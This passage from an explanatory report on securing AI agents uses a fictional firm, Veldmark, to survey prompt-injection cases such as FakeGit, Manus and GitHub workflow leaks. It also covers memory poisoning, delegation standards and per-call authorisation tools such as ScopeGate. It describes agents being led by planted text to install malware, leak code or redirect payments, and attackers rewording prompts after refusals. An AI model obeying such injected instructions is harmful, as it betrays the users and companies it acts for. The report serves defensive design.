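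Criminals have also started to write for agents. Help Net Security's *AI agents tricked into recommending malicious GitHub repositories* (2026) covers FakeGit, the largest real campaign. The company Island found about 7,600 malicious repositories, more than 800 of which posed as add-ons for AI agents. The repositories spread software that steals passwords and active sessions. By July 2026, files in about 200 of them had been downloaded more than 14 million times.

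FakeGit is serious, but its connection to agents is weaker than its size suggests, because it also targets people directly and not every download means a victim. Island showed agents passing on the attackers' instructions only in its own tests. Those tests are still worrying because the agents found a malicious repository without being given a link, while looking for a new tool, and treated its description as genuine documentation.

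A smaller case is closer to the problem at Veldmark. According to *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026), the company Forever Security described in October an instruction file found in a Downloads folder. The file was meant to get Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to install a malicious package. Like FakeGit, it is evidence that attackers now expect agents to read what they write. Neither report establishes that a company's agent followed the instructions and caused a loss, so the Cline case remains the stronger evidence of actual harm.

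### How well agents resist

Four of these tests give some idea of how agents respond. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* describes one of them, a test by the company Salt Labs of Manus, an agent that can connect to a user's Gmail.

| Who ran the test | Agent | Attempts | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khan | Claude Opus 4.5 in a copy of Cline's set-up | More than one, total not given | The agent installed the researcher's package | Success in every attempt |
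| Noma Security | GitHub's Agentic Workflows | At least one refusal first | The agent leaked private code | Success after adding one word |
| Salt Labs | Manus | Several methods of disguise | Code from an email ran on the agent's machine | Success with a rare encoding |
| Island | Claude Code | Several runs | The agent passed on installation steps for malware | Success in one run, refusal in others |

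Readers can't use the table to rank the models, because each tester had a different goal and counted success differently. It doesn't give rates either, since the testers were looking for a flaw and had no reason to count every failure. Khan's result is for a model from November 2025, and newer ones may do better.

The tests show how attackers adapt. Manus recognised Salt Labs' early attempts and warned the user. The researchers then tried other disguises until one worked, and Manus warned the user only after the code had run. At GitHub, an agent that had refused an instruction complied with a slightly different version. A defence can therefore do very well in a test of known attacks and still fail against an attacker who spends a few hours rewording them.

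If a developer reports that its newest model resists 99% of injections, Veldmark would need to know three more things. The first is how many attempts the attacker had, because a 1% success rate per attempt is very different from 1% after a hundred attempts. The second is what counted as a successful injection, because a model that starts to follow an instruction may stop before doing any damage. The third is who ran the test and whether they could change their approach after each failure.

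### Why a low rate is not enough

Willison, a programmer who writes about AI security, argues that in application security "99% is a failing grade", because an attacker will look for the remaining 1%. His argument fits a channel as open as the support mailbox, where an attacker can send hundreds of messages and a filter that misses 1% of attacks would let through about one in every hundred.

Suppose that Veldmark receives 10,000 hostile messages a year, or about 27 a day, and wants no more than a 1% chance that any of them works. If each has the same independent probability p of success, then

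1 − (1 − p)^10,000 = 0.01,

which gives a p of about 0.000001. The agent could fail on only one message in a million.

Testing could hardly establish such a low rate. If N independent tests produce no successful attacks, the 95% upper bound on the success rate p is given by (1 − p)^N = 0.05, or roughly p = 3/N. A thousand tests without a success therefore rule out only rates above about 0.3%, at which Veldmark could expect 30 successful attacks a year. Supporting a claim of one in a million would take about three million tests without a success.

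These figures again depend on attempts being independent. An average success rate of 1% could mean that every message has a 1% chance of working because the model's output varies, or that one wording in a hundred always works and the rest never do.

| What the attacker sends | If every message has a 1% chance | If 1% of wordings always work |
|---|---|---|
| 100 copies of one randomly chosen wording | 63% chance of at least one success | 1% |
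| 100 randomly chosen wordings | 63% | 63% |
| 100 copies of a wording that has worked before | 63% | 100% |

A published average of 1% is consistent with both columns. In the right-hand column, an attacker who has found a text that works can reuse it, perhaps at other companies too, until somebody changes the agent.

Veldmark may also never see the failed attempts. Khan tested his attack on a copy of Cline's project with his own access to Claude, so none of his tests appeared in Cline's logs. Veldmark's instructions to its agent aren't public, so a fraudster's practice would be less realistic, but the fraudster can use the same model. The fraudster can also write to the support mailbox as a customer and learn from the replies.

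### Closing or narrowing a channel

The surest remedy is to keep outsiders' text from reaching the agent at all. Cline did this when it removed its issue-handling agent. Veldmark can't close its support mailbox, but it could have people read the mail instead, or let the agent read only the messages a clerk selects. Selecting them would take time, and clerks can be fooled too, but strangers could no longer put text into the agent's context whenever they liked.

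Restricting senders is less disruptive. Veldmark could let the agent read mail only from addresses already in its supplier and customer records, provided the mail system verifies that each message came from the sender's domain. This would exclude most strangers, but also any customer who writes from a new address. It wouldn't stop a fraudster who has broken into Brandt's real mailbox. Genuine senders also don't always control every word they send, since they forward messages and attach files from others.

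Stripping content removes some of the places where attackers can hide instructions. Veldmark could give the agent only the visible text of each email, without images, links or unusual encodings. Reddy and Gujral recommend filters of this kind but warn that attackers can also use subtle phrasing, as in EchoLeak. They suggest labelling outside text too, though this works only if the model follows the labels.

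Summarising the email first does not fully protect the agent, because the model that writes the summary reads the hostile text and may repeat the instruction or present it as a fact. "Brandt has changed its bank account and asks us to update it" is an accurate summary of the fraudster's email, but an agent with access to supplier accounts might act on it.

A stronger design has one component read the email and another act on it. The reading component has no tools and returns only a few values in a fixed form. The acting component has the tools but never sees the email. At Veldmark, the reading component might return a request type from a short list, a case number and an amount. Ordinary software would check that the case exists and that the amount isn't more than the customer paid. If the request type were "change of supplier details", the software would create a task for the finance team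 to phone the supplier, and would keep the new account number out of the acting component's context.

Each email needs a separate pass, because if one reader handles all 40 together, the fraudster's message could alter the values for somebody else's refund. If the form includes a free-text "notes" field, the fraudster's instruction can reach the acting agent through it. The outsider also still chooses the values. A customer can claim that undamaged shears arrived broken, and the acting agent may refund her, just as a clerk might. But she can no longer use her complaint to make the agent take a different kind of action.

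This approach makes the agent less flexible. If a customer asks for half her refund on one card and half on another, her request doesn't fit the form, and a person has to handle it. Designs that track where each piece of data came from are meant to restore some of this flexibility while still checking the action.

### Three capabilities in one agent

Simon Willison (2025) argues that data theft becomes possible whenever a system has access to private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out. He calls this combination the "lethal trifecta" and argues that removing one of the three is the only reliable protection. The way to send data out is usually the easiest to remove.

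Security specialists at Amazon Web Services (AWS) and the SANS Institute, a training organisation, advise companies with agents to follow much the same rule and not let any one component hold all three capabilities, Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control* reports. They also insist that "the model is never the control", so an instruction to keep data confidential wouldn't count as removing a capability.

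EchoLeak and ForcedLeak fit the rule well. In both, a stranger's text reached an agent with access to private data, and the data could leave through an image. EchoLeak also shows that checking an agent's list of tools can miss the third capability, because the data could leave through a feature of the chat window.

The rule is harder to apply to the Cline case. Somebody reviewing the agent's permissions would have seen public issues, read-only access to an open-source project's code, and few secrets. The publishing keys were in another job, which the agent could affect only through the cache. To apply the rule correctly, Cline would have had to ask what someone could reach by running commands on the agent's machine.

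The change to Brandt's account exposes a larger gap, since the fraud does not require any data to leave Veldmark. An agent that reads outside email and can edit supplier accounts, but has no access to secrets and no way to send messages, would pass Willison's test and could still cost Veldmark 80,000 euros. Willison's rule is meant to prevent data theft, so Veldmark should extend it by treating any action with serious consequences as equivalent to a way to send data out.

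A common objection is that many useful agents need all three capabilities. A support agent has to read a customer's message, look up her order and reply. Even if Veldmark had separate agents for support and finance, the support agent would still need all three.

| Design | Private data | Outsiders' text | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veldmark's present agent | Payroll, cases, supplier records | All incoming mail | Email to any address |
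| Separate support agent | All customer cases | All incoming mail | Email to any address |
| Separate finance agent without email | Payroll | Only what finance staff paste in | None by email |
| Support agent limited to one case at a time | One customer's case | That customer's messages | Email to the address on file |

The last design still has all three capabilities, but an attacker can do much less with them. A customer who misdirects the agent can only make it send her own data to her own address. To get anything else, she would have to make the agent open a second case, and the software that loads the cases would prevent that. The objection is correct that companies can't always remove a capability, but they can often limit the agent's private data to that of the person whose text it is reading.

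This also has drawbacks. A customer who legitimately wants her answer sent to a work address has to wait for a clerk to confirm it. The software also has to assign each email to the right case, because a fraudster's message filed under case 4471 would reach an agent that holds another person's data. Some jobs can't be divided by case. An agent that compares complaints from 500 customers has to read all of them together. Veldmark could let that agent write a report for staff, but not issue refunds, send email or include images that load from outside.

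### Memory as a delayed channel

Many agents keep notes between tasks, such as a user's preferences or a summary of an earlier conversation. If an outsider's text gets into these notes, it can influence a task that somebody else starts much later. Siu and colleagues call this memory poisoning. In their model, an agent chooses its next action based on the user's prompt, the record of the current task and its stored memory. A new task has a new prompt and an empty record, but the memory carries over.

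Suppose the model refuses to change Brandt's account when it reads the fraudster's email, but saves a note that Brandt now uses a different bank. Three weeks later, the finance manager asks the agent to check that the supplier records are up to date. The agent retrieves the note, sees that the record doesn't match and proposes the change. The manager is signed in, nobody has sent a suspicious email that day, and the text comes from the agent's own memory. The fraudster's claim also now comes up while the agent is working for a more senior employee, whose request the model may have more reason to act on.

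Deleting the email wouldn't help, because the note is a separate copy. Siu and colleagues point out that a violation at one step corrupts the context for later steps, so a company has to keep checking even when each new request looks normal.

Novee Security demonstrated a similar delay in an OpenAI Codex workflow for detecting duplicate issues, where one run could leave a malicious file that manipulated a second agent in the next. The outsider in *Agents of Chaos* also relied on the agent's memory, which held a link to the rulebook the outsider kept editing. Malicious instructions can also sit in ordinary business records, such as a form entry in Salesforce, until an agent opens the record.

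Hashemi Natanzi and Tang list memory isolation, source labels and freshness checks among the defences. At Veldmark, isolation would keep notes from the clerk's tasks out of the finance manager's. A source label would show that the note about Brandt's bank came from an unverified email, so software could keep it out of payment tasks. An expiry date would limit how long a bad note lasts, although the fraudster could send another email.

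Veldmark could go further and prevent the agent from saving anything during a task in which it has read outside mail. The agent would then forget that a customer prefers phone calls, unless a clerk entered the preference in her record. The agent doesn't need to remember anything about supplier accounts, because the supplier database already holds the current account number and the finance team can record when it last confirmed that number by phone.

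## Whose permissions the agent uses

An agent can carry out a request only if some credential permits the action, whether the request comes from the support clerk, a stranger's email or a false note in the agent's memory. Companies can arrange those credentials in four ways. The agent can borrow the rights of whoever is asking, have its own identity and rights, run on the credentials of the employee who built it, or share a service account with other programs. In guidance from July 2026, Microsoft observes that teams consistently fail to say clearly which identity an agent acts under. They often discover this during an incident, when the logs record which tool the agent called but not who authorised the call.

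### Four arrangements

| Arrangement | What the clerk can gain by asking | Whom the payment system's log names | What happens when no user is present |
|---|---|---|---|
| The requester's rights | Nothing beyond the clerk's own rights | The clerk, and the agent too if the credential identifies both | The agent has no rights to borrow, unless someone left it a standing permission |
| The agent's own identity | Anything the agent may do | The agent, but not the person who asked | The agent works as usual, with all its rights |
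| The maker's credentials | Anything the maker may do through the connected tools | The maker, who may know nothing about it | The agent works until the maker's access ends |
| A shared service account | Anything the account may do through the connected tools | An account that several programs use | The agent works as usual |

Having the agent borrow the user's permissions is the best protection against an unauthorised insider, but an outsider who misdirects the agent can still use those permissions. If the agent borrows them by working inside the user's own session, the log records every action as the user's, and nobody can later tell which ones were the agent's.

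An agent with its own identity is easier to manage because Veldmark can see what that agent did and disable it without locking anyone out. But unless another check takes the requester into account, everyone who can reach the agent can use all its permissions.

An agent that runs on its maker's credentials works as soon as the maker logs in to each tool, and colleagues don't need their own accounts. However, sharing the agent then amounts to sharing the maker's login. If a Veldmark administrator connected the supplier database this way, a clerk could use the agent to change records as the administrator, and the changes would appear in the log under the administrator's name. The agent would also gain any access its maker gained through a promotion. If the maker left, closing their account would stop the agent, so the IT department might be tempted to keep it open.

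A shared service account has similar problems, and the log doesn't even show a person's name. Suppose Veldmark's agent uses the same account as its nightly bookkeeping export. The export needs access to the ledger, so the agent gets that access too. If someone misuses the agent and Veldmark changes the account's key, the export will also stop. Microsoft warns that when several agents share a secret, nobody can tell which one acted, and revoking access becomes slow and incomplete.

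Surapani and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata, an identity software company, in which only 28% of organisations could trace agent actions to a responsible person across all their systems. They point out that an action with a valid credential but no traceable requester can be more dangerous than one with no credential, because it looks legitimate.

### The overlap rule

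Veldmark's agent currently has its own rights, and its harness doesn't compare them with the requester's. The clerk can therefore obtain payroll data and refunds of up to 5,000 euros, which meets the formal condition for a confused deputy. A better rule is to allow an action only if both the agent and the requester have the right to it:

permitted actions = agent's rights ∩ requester's rights,

where ∩ means the overlap of the two sets. For refunds, the limit is the smaller of the two amounts, so the clerk gets min(5,000, 200) = 200 euros.

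| Requester | With the agent's own rights | With the overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Support clerk | Cases, payroll, refunds up to 5,000 euros, changes to supplier accounts | Cases, refunds up to 200 euros |
| Finance manager | The same | Cases, payroll, refunds up to 5,000 euros |
| Warehouse employee | The same | Nothing |

The right-hand column no longer includes changing supplier accounts because neither the clerk nor the manager has that right, even though the agent is still connected to the supplier database. The overlap also limits what the agent can do for senior staff. Even if the finance manager may approve large transfers on the bank's website, the agent can't make them for her, because it doesn't have that right itself.

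Veldmark could apply this rule in its harness, but the payment system would still accept the agent's full credential from anyone who bypassed the harness. It would be safer if the payment system received both identities and checked them itself. Surapani and colleagues call this server-mediated delegation and consider it the closest of three patterns to checking every access. In agent-mediated delegation, the agent carries the authority and uses it at its own discretion, which is simple but most exposed to confused-deputy attacks. In owner-mediated delegation, a person or policy approves each action at the time. Surapani and colleagues suggest using the agent-mediated pattern for low-risk reading, the server-mediated one for medium-risk work, and fresh approval from the owner for payments, deletions and messages to outsiders.

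The overlap rule gives the agent no permissions when there is no requester. Suppose Veldmark wants the agent to sort new mail at night. Veldmark should give the night job its own identity, with permission to read the mailbox and attach messages to cases but not to issue refunds or read payroll. Anything else can wait until the clerk arrives. Falling back on the agent's full rights would be the worst solution, because a fraudster who wrote at 3 a.m. could then get more than one who wrote while the clerk was working.

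### Two people in one chat

The overlap rule is not enough in a group chat. If the finance manager shares a chat with the clerk and the agent, and the manager asks what the support team earned last month, the rule permits the query. The clerk can then read the answer, as a contractor could in a shared channel.

The requester's rights should limit what Veldmark's agent does, and the rights of everyone who can read the channel should limit what it discloses there. Limiting the agent's actions to those everyone in the chat may take would be needlessly strict. The manager couldn't issue a refund of 1,000 euros while the clerk was present, even though watching a refund doesn't give the clerk the power to make one. These two limits are inferred from Veldmark's situation, not taken from a published standard.

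If r is the requester and C is the set of people who can read the channel, then the agent may

- perform an action only if it is in the agent's rights ∩ r's rights
- post information only if every member of C may see it.

| Request in the shared chat | May the agent do it? | May the result appear in the chat? |
|---|---|---|
| Manager: refund 1,000 euros on case 4480 | Yes | Yes, because both may read cases |
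| Clerk: refund 1,000 euros on case 4480 | No | There is no result |
| Manager: list last month's support salaries | Yes | No, so the agent sends it to her privately |
| Clerk: list last month's support salaries | No | There is no result |

C has to include everyone who can open the channel's history, since a colleague who joins next week may be able to read today's messages. The second limit also has to cover conclusions drawn from protected data. If the manager asks whether the support team is over its salary budget, even a "yes" reveals something about payroll. Veldmark could treat any answer that uses payroll as payroll data unless the finance team has decided that others may see it. This is cautious, but otherwise the model would have to judge how much each answer reveals.

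Even with both limits, the clerk's words might influence what the agent does for the manager. Suppose the clerk writes that case 4482 should get 3,000 euros back, and the manager, thinking of earlier messages, tells the agent to deal with everything above. The agent may then pay the 3,000 euros with the manager's rights. She might have wanted that, but she might not have read the clerk's message. Before the agent acts, the harness should show her each refund that would use her authority and ask her to approve it. It should also keep her payroll queries in a separate private conversation.

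### Delegation step by step

Delegation passes a limited part of one party's authority to another. It normally relies on a token, a piece of digital text that a system accepts as evidence of permission. For a refund on case 4471, it could work like this:

1. The clerk signs in through Veldmark's identity system and asks for the refund.
2. The agent proves its own identity with a separate, short-lived credential. This credential doesn't permit any refunds.
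3. The harness creates a task record that names the clerk and the agent. It allows one refund on case 4471 of up to 200 euros and expires after ten minutes.
4. An authorisation server, the software that issues tokens, checks the rights of both. It then issues a token that identifies them, contains the task's limits and works only with the payment system.
5. The payment system checks that the token is meant for it, is still valid and covers the proposed refund. It then pays.
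6. If the agent needs a sub-agent, a helper to which it gives part of the work, the authorisation server issues the helper another token with no more authority than the agent's own. A helper that only reads the case gets no right to refund anything.
7. When the task ends, the server revokes any tokens that haven't expired.

Step 3 is difficult, as an example from Surapani and colleagues shows. A user asks for the cheapest flight to Tokyo next Tuesday. A token can carry a spending limit of 1,500 dollars, but there is no standard way to express "the cheapest flight" so that a payment system can check it. If the model translates the request into limits, text that misleads the model could also make the limits too broad. Surapani and colleagues suggest approved templates for common tasks as one solution. Veldmark could have a refund template with fields for a case number and an amount, and ordinary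 software could fill in the maximum from the clerk's role.

Step 6 narrows each token separately, which doesn't limit the total. If the agent has a 200-euro limit and gives five helpers tokens for 200 euros each, none of them has more authority than the agent, but together they can pay out 1,000 euros. To prevent this, the payment system would have to count all five refunds against the same task. A token can also remain valid for several minutes after the clerk has cancelled the request, unless the cancellation triggers step 7.

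### What the standards supply

Most of these steps use OAuth, a widely deployed framework that lets a person give software limited access to a service without sharing a password. OAuth token exchange lets a program trade one token for another that works with the next service, and the new token can record on whose behalf the program is acting. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, standardized token exchange in 2020. It can produce the narrower token in step 6, but the company still has to decide in its own policy how narrow that token should be.

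Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), a specification revised on 28 July, requires each token an agent uses to connect to a tool to name the server that will receive it. The server must reject tokens issued for anyone else and must not pass a token on to another service. If Veldmark's agent had a token for reading cases, a malicious case-reading server couldn't use it to issue refunds. When a token lacks a permission that an action needs, the server can list what is missing and the agent can request a new token. This process, called step-up authorisation, lets an agent start with very few rights.

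But tokens can also gain permissions during a session. Under Model Context Protocol's step-up procedure, the software should request new permissions together with those it asked for earlier, so that it keeps the access it still needs. After an hour of varied work, the agent could hold every permission it had needed. Veldmark can avoid this by starting each task with a fresh token.

The protocol's authorisation rules are also optional, and they govern the connection between one client and one server, not a chain of agents. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) points out that a typical set-up isn't a simple two-party interaction and may cross organisational boundaries.

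The IETF is trying to combine existing standards into one framework for agents. The draft *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) treats an agent as a workload, meaning a running piece of software that needs its own identity. When an agent works for someone, its token should identify both the agent and the user, and the system that receives the token must consider both when deciding on access. An agent can also obtain authority of its own, which would suit Veldmark's night job. The draft forbids giving the model any credentials, so an injected instruction can't make the model reveal them. It also calls fixed keys unsuitable for agents.

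According to Kasselman and colleagues, if the agent asks the manager in chat to approve a refund and she types "yes", her answer doesn't by itself authorise anything. The software has to turn it into an approval that the authorisation server issues and other systems can verify, for example through a prompt on her phone. The draft doesn't cover how to translate a task into specific permissions, so Veldmark would still have to solve step 3 itself.

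| Part of delegation | What supplies it | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic delegated access | OAuth 2.0 | Published standard |
| Trading one token for another | OAuth token exchange | Published standard |
| Binding a token to one tool server, and requesting more rights | Model Context Protocol | Current project specification, with optional authorisation |
| The version of OAuth that the protocol uses | OAuth 2.1 | Still a draft, with submission for approval planned for December 2026 |
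| Combining user and agent identities in one framework | IETF work on agent authentication | Working-group draft |
| Turning a request in ordinary language into enforceable limits | No common standard | Open problem |

When Surapani and colleagues reviewed the IETF work on 16 August, the draft by Kasselman and colleagues was an individual proposal. By 9 September, an IETF working group on workload identity had adopted it and replaced it with a draft of its own. Adoption means the group has agreed to develop the text, not that the IETF has approved it.

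IDPro's *Assembly Required*, an article by one of the draft's authors, argues that the field has "an assembly gap" rather than a standards gap. This is largely right for identity and tokens but less convincing for task limits, because combining existing token formats won't determine what "deal with anything routine" permits. The IETF's *WIMSE Interim* (2026), the minutes of a June meeting, records the more modest view that identity has to come before authorisation and that no single solution will cover everything.

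### Testing delegation with a hijacked agent

Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, propose a strict test of such arrangements. They assume that an attacker completely controls the model's output, and ask what the surrounding system would still prevent. A good system should meet five goals:

1. A hijacked agent can't use more authority than someone explicitly delegated to it.
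2. Each further delegation can only narrow that authority.
3. A thief can't use a stolen credential from a different program.
4. The company can quickly revoke a compromised agent's authority.
5. The company can trace every privileged action through the chain of delegation.

This test is useful because it doesn't depend on how often injections succeed against a model. Veldmark would assume that every injection sent by email succeeds, then check what the agent's tokens allow.

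Researchers first built a basic set-up in which agents pass one broad credential to each other and the model decides whether an action is permitted. This set-up failed against all four attacks they tried: misuse of legitimate authority, token theft, privilege escalation and compromise of a sub-agent. They then examined three popular frameworks for building agents, along with the Model Context Protocol. They ran test scenarios only on LangGraph, with a script in place of a model. They inspected the code of the other two frameworks, CrewAI and AutoGen, and read the protocol's specification.

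None of the three frameworks confined a hijacked agent by default. Dantuluri and Sundi acknowledge that none is presented as an authorisation system, so a developer who adds proper controls could get a different result. The protocol did somewhat better because it binds tokens to one server, but it doesn't require authority to narrow as one agent delegates to another. Dantuluri and Sundi rate its support for rotating keys and revoking access as partial in one table and absent in another.

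The pair also built a broker, a program that checks tokens between the agents and their tools. It resisted 11 attacks on its design and rejected all 200,000 forged tokens. In 2,000 simulated cases, a compromised sub-agent could take an average of 1.5 of 8,100 possible actions, compared with all 8,100 when agents shared one broad credential. Each check took about 2.6 millionths of a second, so the delay is not a good reason to omit them.

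These results mainly confirm that the broker enforces the limits it receives. The average of 1.5 depends on how small the delegated tasks were, and the tests did not include a live model or real business systems. Dantuluri and Sundi work for VotalAI, which sells a product for this purpose, and they have not released the broker for others to test. The broker also relied on programs proving their identities correctly. In one test, an attacker who could present the victim's identity used a stolen token.

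A broker of this kind also can't detect misuse within the delegated limits. If the clerk delegates refunds of up to 200 euros on any case, a fraudster's email could still get the agent to refund 150 euros to the wrong customer. Limiting the token to case 4471 would prevent that, but would require a new token for each case.

Deployments may fall well short of the specifications. Dantuluri and Sundi cite a study by Zhou and colleagues of 7,973 live remote servers that use the Model Context Protocol. More than 40% offered tools without authentication, and all 119 servers the team tested with OAuth had at least one authentication flaw.

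### Three architectures compared

Surapani and colleagues compare two architectures that companies can deploy now and a hypothetical third. In the first, a company connects its agent to tools through the Model Context Protocol and OAuth. The second is Amazon Bedrock Agents, a managed cloud service in which each agent runs under a role with set permissions. In the third, one company's agent passes work to another company's agent, and the two companies share no identity system, rules or logs.

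| Requirement | Model Context Protocol with OAuth | Amazon Bedrock Agents | Agents of two companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing an action to those responsible | Partial | Substantial | None |
| Stating explicitly what someone delegated | Substantial | Partial | None |
| Narrowing authority from agent to agent | None | None | None |
| Limiting what an agent can learn by combining sources | None | None | None |
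| Ending authority in time | Substantial | Substantial | None |
| Checking each call outside the model | Substantial | Substantial | None |
| Keeping reliable records | Partial | Substantial | None |

The ratings come from specifications and product documentation, not audits of working systems. The third column is more a warning than a finding because it relies on a constructed example, and no documented implementation was found.

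Amazon's rating for tracing is "substantial" because every call can be traced to the agent's role, but the record doesn't identify the person for whom the agent acted. Veldmark couldn't tell from it whether the clerk or the manager had asked for payroll, so its harness would have to record who made the request and link that to each call.

The third row matters most for sub-agents. In Amazon's service, an agent calls another using its role's permissions rather than a smaller set derived from the user's request. Surapani and colleagues attribute many of the gaps in all three designs to components passing along credentials without a description of the task. They recommend combining the protocol's limited tokens and Amazon's identities and logs with a separate check on each call.

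### How Microsoft and NVIDIA approach it

Microsoft recommends giving each agent a dedicated identity, a named human owner and a written purpose. The identity stays the same, but extra rights should last only as long as the work that needs them. Logs should record the agent, its role, the resource, the action and any user the agent acted for. Microsoft also recommends that each system check permissions again rather than rely on an earlier system's check.

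NVIDIA's reference design, the *Enterprise Tool Access Model*, places more emphasis on the user. The agent works with a subset of its user's permissions, "never a separate authority", and a delegation record determines that subset for each engagement. A separate program, the credential proxy, holds the passwords and keys and makes calls for the agent, so they never enter the agent's process.

The two approaches are compatible because an agent can have its own identity without having independent authority. Veldmark could register its agent as Microsoft suggests and still limit each staff request to a subset of the requester's permissions, as NVIDIA does. The night job needs something closer to Microsoft's approach because it has no user whose permissions it could use.

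### Whether an agent should have all its user's rights

The overlap rule sets an upper limit on what an agent may do for the clerk, but Veldmark still has to decide how much of that to allow. If the agent may do everything the clerk may do, Veldmark can use the permissions it already maintains for the clerk, and the clerk gains no new power. A more restricted agent would need a second set of permissions and leave the clerk with more work to do by hand.

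Michael Scott, head of information security at the data-access company Immuta, disagrees in Help Net Security's *Immuta CISO predicts critical AI incidents at major enterprises within 18 months*. He argues that companies should treat agents as "lower-trust identities" because agents may complete a task in ways that nobody anticipated when granting the permissions. For example, an agent might use a programming interface that its user had access to but never intended to use. He also wants agents to lose their permissions when the work ends.

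His argument is convincing, though it rests on his professional judgement and not on a comparison of incidents under different arrangements. Immuta also has a commercial interest in tighter control of data. Many employees have old permissions that cause little trouble because they have forgotten them or never had a reason to use them. But an agent that searches every folder its user can open may find a salary spreadsheet that somebody shared with the whole company by mistake. The risk from outsiders also strengthens the case.

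However, rights can be cut too far. Surapani and colleagues warn that burdensome controls can drive employees to create agents that the company doesn't know about. A clerk who can't get ordinary work done through Veldmark's agent might connect a private one to the support mailbox, with no overlap rule. Microsoft describes the opposite mistake, in which a team gives an agent a broad read-only role because that is quick, then later grants it more access than it needs to fix what it finds.

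The agent's rights can vary with the task. When the clerk types a case number and an amount, Veldmark could allow the full 200 euros, because the clerk has chosen the refund. When the clerk asks the agent to work through the morning's mail, outsiders' text has much more influence on which refunds the agent proposes. Veldmark could then let the agent read cases and prepare refunds, but give it a token to pay only the refunds the clerk selects.

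## Checking each action before it happens

An agent can call a permitted tool with a forbidden value even when the right person has signed in and the agent has only that person's rights. Suppose Veldmark's finance team starts using the agent to update supplier accounts, on condition that someone has confirmed each new account number by phone. The finance manager asks the agent to update the supplier records. The agent finds the fraudster's email about Brandt and proposes a call that would change Brandt's payout account to the fraudster's. Only the account number in this call is wrong, because the manager is allowed to make such changes and the agent needs the tool to make them.

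Capability gating means deciding in advance which tools an agent can call. Per-call authorisation means checking each proposed tool call, including its values, before it runs. Suppose the agent is working for requester u and the model proposes calling tool f with values x. Capability gating requires only that f ∈ F, where F is the set of tools the agent has. Per-call authorisation requires that (u, f, x) ∈ P, where P is the set of combinations the company's policy permits. Many systems also check the format of the values.

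| Check | What it examines | Result for the fraudster's account number |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gating | The name of the tool | Pass, because the finance team needs the tool |
| Format check | Whether the number is a well-formed account number | Pass |
| Per-call authorisation | Whether the manager may set Brandt's account to this number | Refusal, if the policy covers account numbers |

### What three frameworks do by default

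Developers often build agents on a framework, a library of ready-made code that connects a model to tools. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) audited three: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which gives agents access to Stripe, a payment company. The audit examined specific versions of their public code to see what happens after the model proposes a tool call and before the tool runs. All three let a developer choose which tools the agent has. By default, none of them checks the values in the proposed call against a policy and refuses the call if they don't comply.

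LangChain's software finds the tool by name, usually checks the format of the input and runs the tool. LlamaIndex does much the same. Stripe's toolkit adds a list of permitted actions and keys with restricted rights, but within those limits its public code passes on whatever amount or customer the model supplies. Mellafe Zuvic didn't examine Stripe's own servers, which may check more. In a test with a mock payment system, he gave LangChain a tool call that redirected a merchant's payouts to an attacker, and LangChain ran it.

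He presents these as design choices rather than security flaws, since a developer can add a policy check or human approval. But a team that wanted an agent quickly, as Veldmark's did, could easily end up without either.

### How often models propose such calls

The missing check matters only if models propose unauthorised calls. Mellafe Zuvic summarises his own companion test of 27 models, in which injected text presented the harmful action as a necessary part of the user's task. The 12 cheaper models, of the kind a company might choose for large volumes of routine work, attempted the unauthorised call at a mean rate of 60.3%, compared with 18.9% for the 15 flagship models. These rates cover attempts only, because the test software blocked every real effect.

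Individual models varied widely around these averages, from zero for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview to 100% for GPT-4o mini, and some flagships also did badly. Wording mattered too. In a separate comparison, Gemma 3 12B never followed a crude injection but attempted the call in 57% of trials when the text fitted the task. A company that tests its agent only with crude messages could therefore get a very misleading result. Veldmark might save money by having a cheap model sort its mail, but that job exposes a model to strangers more than any other.

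### ScopeGate's five checks

Mellafe Zuvic built a control called ScopeGate, which sits between the model and the tools. It is ordinary software with no language model in it, and it examines each proposed call in this order:

1. **Scope.** The policy must list the tool.
2. **Permitted values.** If the policy restricts a value, such as an account number or a web address, the value must be on the approved list.
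3. **Money ceiling.** For payments and refunds, the amount must be an ordinary number between zero and a set maximum.
4. **Protection against repeats.** Where the policy requires it, the call must carry a unique key that comes from the surrounding software and not from the model. The payment system can use the key to recognise a second attempt at the same payment.
5. **Default denial.** ScopeGate allows the call only if it has passed every check. Any error counts as a refusal.

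The table runs three calls through these checks at Veldmark.

| Check | Brandt's account changed to the fraudster's, for the manager | Refund of 3,000 euros, for the clerk | Refund of 150 euros to the wrong customer, for the clerk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Permitted values | Refusal, because finance hasn't confirmed this number | Pass | Pass |
| Money ceiling | Not reached | Refusal, because the clerk's limit is 200 euros | Pass |
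| Protection against repeats | Not reached | Not reached | Pass |
| Outcome | Refused | Refused | Allowed |

ScopeGate attaches the money ceiling to the tool, so Veldmark would have to load a different policy for the clerk than for the manager.

The protection for Brandt's account depends on the accuracy of the list of approved numbers. Mellafe Zuvic insists that nothing in the policy may come from a model's output, even indirectly. If Veldmark had the agent compile the list from old supplier emails, the fraudster's number could end up on it. Someone in finance should enter each number after the phone call.

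### What the ScopeGate tests establish

ScopeGate allowed none of 48 fixed attempts to get around it, including some that used invisible characters, lookalike letters or impossible amounts. In another test, an attacking model received ScopeGate's reason for each refusal and tried again. Over 40 rounds, the model made 29 unauthorised attempts, and ScopeGate refused them all. In the other 11 rounds, it made nine malformed calls and two harmless ones.

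ScopeGate always gives the same answer to the same call under the same policy, so these tests mainly serve to find mistakes in its code. The fixed attempts exposed one in an earlier version, which accepted the special value that computers use for "not a number" because it only checked whether an amount was above the ceiling. A single author tested his own control on a small set of attacks with mock payments, so other testers might find more mistakes.

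There is less evidence on wrongful refusals. ScopeGate refused none of 10 harmless calls, but a control that refused a quarter of harmless calls would still allow all 10 about 6% of the time (0.75^10). Veldmark would learn more by replaying a month of its own refunds.

### Policy engines and default denial

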